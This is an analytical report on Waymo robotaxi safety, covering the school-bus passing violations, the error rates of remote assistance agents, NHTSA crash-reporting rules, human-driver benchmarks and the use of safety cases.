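Nobody was hurt. Waymo designed its November fix for a car that has detected the bus's active signals but assesses that it is in the way. The fix may not help a car that has just received information that the signals are off. The violation therefore shows that the same thing could happen in another way, but not that the fix failed to work as designed.

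### What a "No" is worth

The agent's answer is another noisy observation. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are active and the agent answers wrongly 2% of the time (both numbers are invented). In 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 900, and the agent wrongly says "No" in 18 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and the agent correctly says "No" in 98. The probability that the signals are active after a "No" is therefore

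18 ÷ (18 + 98) = 0.155

or about 16%, even though the agent is right 98% of the time.

The car had already stopped and a "Yes" would have kept it there, so only a "No" could change what it did. In the example, obeying every "No" avoids 98 unnecessary waits but causes 18 illegal passes. That is worthwhile only if an illegal pass is less than 5.4 times (98 ÷ 18) as bad as an unnecessary wait. If it is 1,000 times as bad, a single "No" would justify driving on only if the agent's error rate were below about 1 in 9,000.

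With a 16% chance that children are boarding, the car should keep waiting. It had no passenger to delay, and waiting helps it find out whether children are boarding, because a bus that is loading them will soon turn off its signals and leave. If the bus still hasn't moved after several minutes, it may have broken down, and asking for help makes more sense than waiting.

A second agent's answer adds less if its errors have the same cause as the first agent's, as with a second reading from the obstacle detector. The table continues the example under three assumptions.

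| Agents' errors | Signals active after one "No" | After a second agent's "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, independent | 16% | 0.4% |
| 2%, but half of the missed signals come from video that misleads every agent | 16% | 9% |
| 20% on the hard cases that cars send, independent | 69% | 36% |

The last row matters because an error rate measured over all questions includes many easy ones. If cars send questions about school buses mainly when the signals are hard to see, the agent may also have trouble seeing them. In that case, the signals would still be more likely on than off after one "No".

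The other traffic could have misled both the car and the agent. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car to send its question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. Drivers copy one another, so four drivers passing a bus are weaker evidence that its signals are off than four independent observations would be.

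### Where the error came from

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings in its headline. The agent gave a wrong answer, but the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report does not describe what the agent could see, how long they had to answer, or what training Waymo had provided. If the video was blurred or cut off the stop arms, better training might not have helped.

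The wording of the question may have contributed. The question asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could answer either part. It also doesn't specify how an agent who can't see the signals should answer. Asking the agent to confirm that the stop arms are folded in and the red lights are off would be safer, because an unsure agent would have no reason to say yes.

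Perception may also have played a part. The car detected enough to stop, but even in clear daylight it sent a query about whether the signals were active. The NTSB has not published how confident the software was, so the query may have reflected low confidence or been a routine check.

The rule for using the agent's answer deserves the most attention, because it let the car move after a single wrong answer. If the cameras could still see the stop arms, the software should have weighed that evidence against the answer. Keeping the car stopped until the software and the agent agreed it could go would have protected against mistakes caused by poor training, a confusing question or a poor video feed, but not if the software had also failed to recognize the signals.

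Waymo could test such a rule by simulating remote agents who sometimes answer wrongly. Almost six weeks before the January violation, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses, the criteria for letting a car pass one, and how the company changes the interface its agents use.

### Waymo's defence and its critics

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS News that none of the incidents involved a collision and that Waymo's cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week safely, and better than human drivers do. He also pointed out that human drivers in Austin had illegally passed stopped school buses more than 10,000 times a year. In the recall report, Waymo says its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

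The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Two dozen illegal passes without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 12% per pass, at 95% confidence. A car's ability to detect pedestrians also helps less when a bus hides them, as the Suburban hid the girl in Santa Monica.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disputes the comparison with human drivers. He estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that Waymo's violation rate is perhaps ten times the human one. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year. Their violation rate would equal the human rate if they accounted for about 0.5% of all encounters between cars and stopped school buses in Austin, and would be ten times as high if they accounted for only 0.05%. Neither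 Peña's statement nor Koopman's article gives the actual share.

Koopman also argues that a person who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. Waymo's fleet drives about as far as 8,000 typical American drivers, so the same number of violations is a much lower rate per mile for the fleet than for one person. But a software fault can affect every car at once, which makes it more important to decide when a company should take its cars off the road.

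In Austin, Waymo could have avoided the problem by suspending service for about eight hours on school days, though this would have inconvenienced passengers and reduced its revenue. Koopman suggests two less drastic options: putting human safety drivers in the cars, or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Waymo has restricted its service because of other faults. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits in April 2026 after finding that its cars might drive into floodwater, and later restricted freeway driving because they might enter closed construction zones. It had no finished fix for those faults, but believed it had one for the school bus problem in Austin.

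### What is still under investigation

A Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus on 25 March while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026), and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation. CBS News reported when the investigation opened that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

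NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations NHTSA identified came after Waymo finished installing its fix, and that the agency will examine the fix and the causes of the later violations. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

The fix may have reduced violations even if most of them came after it. Only about 13 of the roughly 36 school weeks had passed by 17 November, so even if the weekly rate had dropped by 40% on that date, more than half of the school year's violations would still have come afterwards. Measuring the change requires the number of violations and the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus, before and after the fix. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters. The total number of incidents is confidential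 in the agency's latest filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

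## What crash records can and cannot show

A driverless car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not appear in federal crash data. Most studies of driverless cars use those data. The data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, but much weaker evidence about deaths, other companies or the next software version.

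### What companies have to report

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes if the automated driving system (ADS) was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a vehicle being towed, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must report other crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the ADS car hit something rather than being hit.

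The public data include the company, the model, the month, the road conditions, the worst injury and a written account of the crash. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency publishes this information as submitted, apart from redactions. Companies can ask to keep the written account confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. They don't have to report how far their cars drive, so the reports alone can't show a crash rate. NHTSA designed the system to give early warning of defects and has declined to collect mileage or near misses, partly because of the extra work for companies.

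Before 16 June 2025, companies had to report any crash with property damage, however slight. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) set a $1,000 damage threshold, which removed many cases in which another vehicle bumped a stationary ADS car. This changes the statistics even if the driving stays the same. Suppose another car hit the ADS car in 80 of 100 minor crashes, and the ADS car did the hitting in the other 20. If half of the 80 fall below the threshold and none of the 20 do, the total drops to 60, and the share in which the ADS car did the hitting rises from 20% to 33%.

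The change may also affect counts of minor injuries. Read strictly, the criteria do not require a company to report a crash in which another car hits the ADS car, the damage is under $1,000 and someone has a minor injury that doesn't need hospital treatment. But Waymo says companies must still report every alleged injury.

### Being in a crash and causing one

A June 2026 report that Waymo filed with NHTSA describes a crash in Scottsdale, Arizona. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reproduces the report. At 2:53 am, a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane with its automated driving system engaged. A speeding SUV crossed two lanes, came up behind the car and hit its right rear corner. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. NHTSA does not correct what companies submit, and this report mistakenly places Scottsdale in California.

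Crashes like this one are common, but in a simple count of injury crashes each has the same weight as a crash in which a Waymo car runs a red light. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes for NHTSA. The ADS car was stationary in about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged, and it was the car in front in 97% of rear-end crashes.

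A car can also contribute to a crash without touching anything, for example by braking so abruptly that two cars behind it collide. NHTSA's order covers such crashes, but Waymo leaves them out of its comparison with human drivers because police data list only the vehicles that made contact.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared how often driverless cars hit another car from behind with how often they were hit from behind. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they hit another car about once for every eight times another car hit them, a ratio of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for human drivers in ordinary traffic is 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one car that hits and one that gets hit.

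A low ratio could also mean that driverless cars brake oddly and get hit more often. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) looked at rear-end crashes in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. They found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human drivers' cars. The interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the data show no sign of a problem but don't quite rule out an equal rate.

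Written accounts are unreliable for judging who hit whom. Jang had a language model read them, and it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the ADS car did the hitting. Jang attributes this to how companies describe their own crashes, and calculated the ratio from the contact points instead.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability of such a result is

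(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

A 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln 20 = 2.996

r ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if no events occur in n miles, we can rule out only rates above 3 ÷ n per mile, at 95% confidence. The rule also gives the limit of about 12% per pass for the two dozen school-bus violations.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016, in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. US drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless fleet is no worse, it must drive

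2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a death. Showing that its rate is at most half the human rate takes 550 million. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. At its recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in July. But the website Humanoid Liability lists a fatal crash involving an empty Waymo car in San Francisco in January 2025. A Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles, including the Waymo, and killed a person. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human rate also includes deaths that a given driver did nothing to cause. With one death instead of none, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and the required distance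 rises to about 435 million miles.

The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving because it includes freeways and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, human drivers on city streets were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have included about six. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. At the human rate, a count of one or fewer would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, and a count of two or fewer 6% of the time. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

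### Building a human benchmark

Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo constructs its human benchmark in four steps:

1. Count the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. Divide by the miles that people drove on the same kinds of road.
3. Give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense districts.
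4. For injury crashes, add an allowance for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

The first step has to be counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. A company's crash rate counts its own crashed vehicles per mile, so comparing it with crashes per mile for all traffic would make the company's cars look about twice as dangerous as they are.

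The table gives some of Waymo's results to June 2026, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The totals in the first three rows are derived from Waymo's percentages. The intervals are calculated from the counts, with the human rate treated as exact.

| Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
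| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles crossing at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury, rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can avoid running into others, but while waiting at a red light it can do little about a driver behind it who doesn't stop.

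The largest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo summarizes the results as 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at junctions. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* adds that suspected serious injuries were 85% lower. The newer figures use the same methods but have not had a separate review.

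### Independent checks

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the account of each ADS crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Their sample included 736 crashes across all companies. They judged that only 22% would or might have been reported, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

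Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than the human rate, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower. The result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 3% higher in Austin, with San Francisco at 35% lower. Waymo had driven too little in Austin for that figure to be reliable. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. The analysis is independent, but the mileage and the written accounts come from Waymo.

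Insurance claims offer another check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, claims were still 86% and 90% lower, respectively.

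### Other companies

Other companies publish little or no mileage, so there is no comparable evidence for them. Crash counts alone are not a substitute, because a company may have more crashes only because its cars drive more.

Jang therefore compared the mix of crash types, which can be done without mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, less than about half as large. But a company's cars could crash ten times as often as human drivers and still have the same mix as Waymo's. Waymo also accounts for most of the data. It enters "none" as the type of driver, whereas Cruise entered "remote", so a researcher who selects only "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

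Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of Cruise's driverless cars that were, or might have been, serious enough to report. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles before its San Francisco accident, so its rate was roughly eight crashes per million miles. In the same data, the rate was 2.4 for human drivers in the San Francisco area and 1.6 for Waymo. Cruise drove mainly in the city itself, where human drivers also crash more, so these rates don't establish that it was worse than a human driver there. But they are a good reason not to apply Waymo's record to other companies.

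### Do the benchmarks flatter Waymo?

Quartz (2026) reports a common objection that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads it has mapped in advance. The benchmark covers the same cities and excludes freeways, which addresses part of the objection, but it can't be adjusted for the time of day. Neither the benchmark nor Waymo's data includes much driving in snow, so the results don't extend to winter driving in a snowy city such as Minneapolis. They don't extend to freeways either.

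The weight given to the dense districts matters more. The table compares, in crashes per million miles, Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes with the rate Teoh and colleagues found across the whole urban area.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the allowance for unreported crashes | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
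| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Without the allowance, the two benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's is still more than three times as high, probably in large part because it gives most weight to the busy streets where Waymo's cars drive. The weighting is reasonable, but San Francisco accounts for over half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers, so the overall result depends heavily on this choice.

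Using the lower rate as the San Francisco benchmark, while keeping the allowance for unreported crashes, lowers the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. Dropping the allowance everywhere as well lowers it to 57%. The 57% figure understates Waymo's advantage because it compares every alleged injury in Waymo's crashes with only the human crashes reported to the police. Waymo still has an advantage after both changes, but its size is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

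Driverless cars also spend much of their time with nobody inside to injure. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupant. Jang found that 14% of the more serious crashes caused an injury when the driverless car was empty, compared with 44% when it had passengers and 66% for human-driven cars. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags are down by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the overall reduction.

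A final objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo answers that its cars replace this mix of drivers, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. The average is the right benchmark for whether Waymo's cars reduce injuries today, but it can't show whether a particular crash was avoidable, which was the issue in Santa Monica.

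### Software that keeps changing

Waymo's 271 million miles to June combine many software versions, and the latest has driven only a small part of them. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes over the 220 million miles to March, the same reduction as in the June update. The overall figure can stay almost the same even when the recent injury rate rises sharply. If that rate had risen by half in the 51 million miles between the two updates, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 80%.

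Waymo could publish results for each version, but the small number of crashes would limit what those results could show. At its average rate, the fleet has about three injury crashes a week and one serious-injury crash every five or six months. A version that doubled the risk of serious injury could be replaced before it had a serious-injury crash.

Waymo argues that combining crash data from different software versions is normal in safety research and measures the technology's overall effect. For new versions, it relies on testing before release. That testing needs its own scrutiny because crash records can miss a fault. The school-bus fault in the August 2025 release hardly affected the crash record, and NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report, not a crash report.

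Counting violations gives an earlier warning of danger than the crash record does. For common kinds of crash, it is reasonable to rely on the crash record, which will eventually include the violations that lead to injuries. But children rarely run out at the moment a car passes a bus, so waiting for the crash record to reveal that danger could mean waiting for a child to be hit.

### Disengagements and simulation

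A disengagement occurs during testing when a safety driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. For years, California required companies that tested on its roads to report their disengagements annually, and commentators often treated the miles between them as a measure of safety.

The number of disengagements depends on the safety driver as well as the software. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that lets the same software try to handle the situation. Driving on empty roads also lowers the count. Cars with nobody at the wheel have no such takeovers to count.

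Taking over also hides what the software would have done, as it did on Uber's test trips. Wiacek's figures for rear-end crashes and same-direction sideswipes show how this could distort the record.

| Situation | Crashes | ADS car hit the other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver on board, ADS engaged | 186 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Safety driver had just taken over | 45 | 14 (31%) |
| No safety driver | 504 | 14 (2.8%) |

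In crashes with a safety driver on board and the ADS engaged, the car was almost never the striking vehicle, probably because drivers took over when it was about to hit something. Without a safety driver, those situations can end in crashes that enter the record. The table doesn't prove this explanation, because the groups also differ in company, city and year, and taking over can itself cause a crash. But it does show that a good record under supervision may not carry over to driverless service.

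Engineers can simulate what the software would have done without a human, and repeat the simulation for every new version. In Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Results on the road are consistent with this, with the largest reductions in junction and single-vehicle crashes, where the car's own driving matters most.

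Past human crashes include only the mistakes that humans make. A human driver waiting behind a school bus's stop arm is unlikely to decide that they are blocking the bus and drive on, so no reconstruction of human crashes would have tested for that fault. The terrain in simulations of the lunar lander had a similar gap, as did the altimeter errors in early simulations of ACAS X.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

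A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with an overall claim, divides it into narrower ones, and states the evidence and assumptions behind each. Waymo's overall claim is that its cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The company lists possible hazards, sets a standard for each, and checks the evidence before it releases new software. After the release, it uses the crash record to test whether this process worked, and acknowledges that the record alone does not show whether its cars are safe enough.

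Suppose a self-driving fleet encounters 3,000 stopped school buses a week, and the company accepts at most one illegal pass in a 36-week school year (both numbers are invented). The probability of an illegal pass must then be at most 1 in 108,000 per encounter. By the rule of three, proving this on the road would take 324,000 encounters without a violation, or three school years. The software would change many times in that period.

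The company can instead divide the hazard into the ways it could happen:

- The car fails to recognize the bus's signals. The company can test this on recordings of real buses, and reuse the same recordings for every new version.
- The car recognizes the signals but drives on anyway. Simulation can test this millions of times, with other traffic placed all around the car.
- The car asks a remote agent and gets a wrong answer. The company can measure how often agents make mistakes on difficult images, and simulate what the car does next.

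The total risk is at most the sum of the three risks, even if the failures share a cause. If the company instead argues that an illegal pass requires two safeguards to fail together, it can multiply the two failure probabilities only if the failures are independent. They may not be, because sun glare could make both safeguards fail at once.

Dividing the hazard into parts doesn't remove the need for data. Repeated recordings of the same bus in the same light provide little more evidence than one test, and the simulator has to match real road conditions. The list of parts can also be incomplete. A safety case that left out the remote agent would not have covered the way a Waymo car passed a bus in January 2026, however good its evidence on the other two points. A safety case still makes such an event easier to interpret, because a single violation can disprove a specific claim even though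 it doesn't affect a crash rate.
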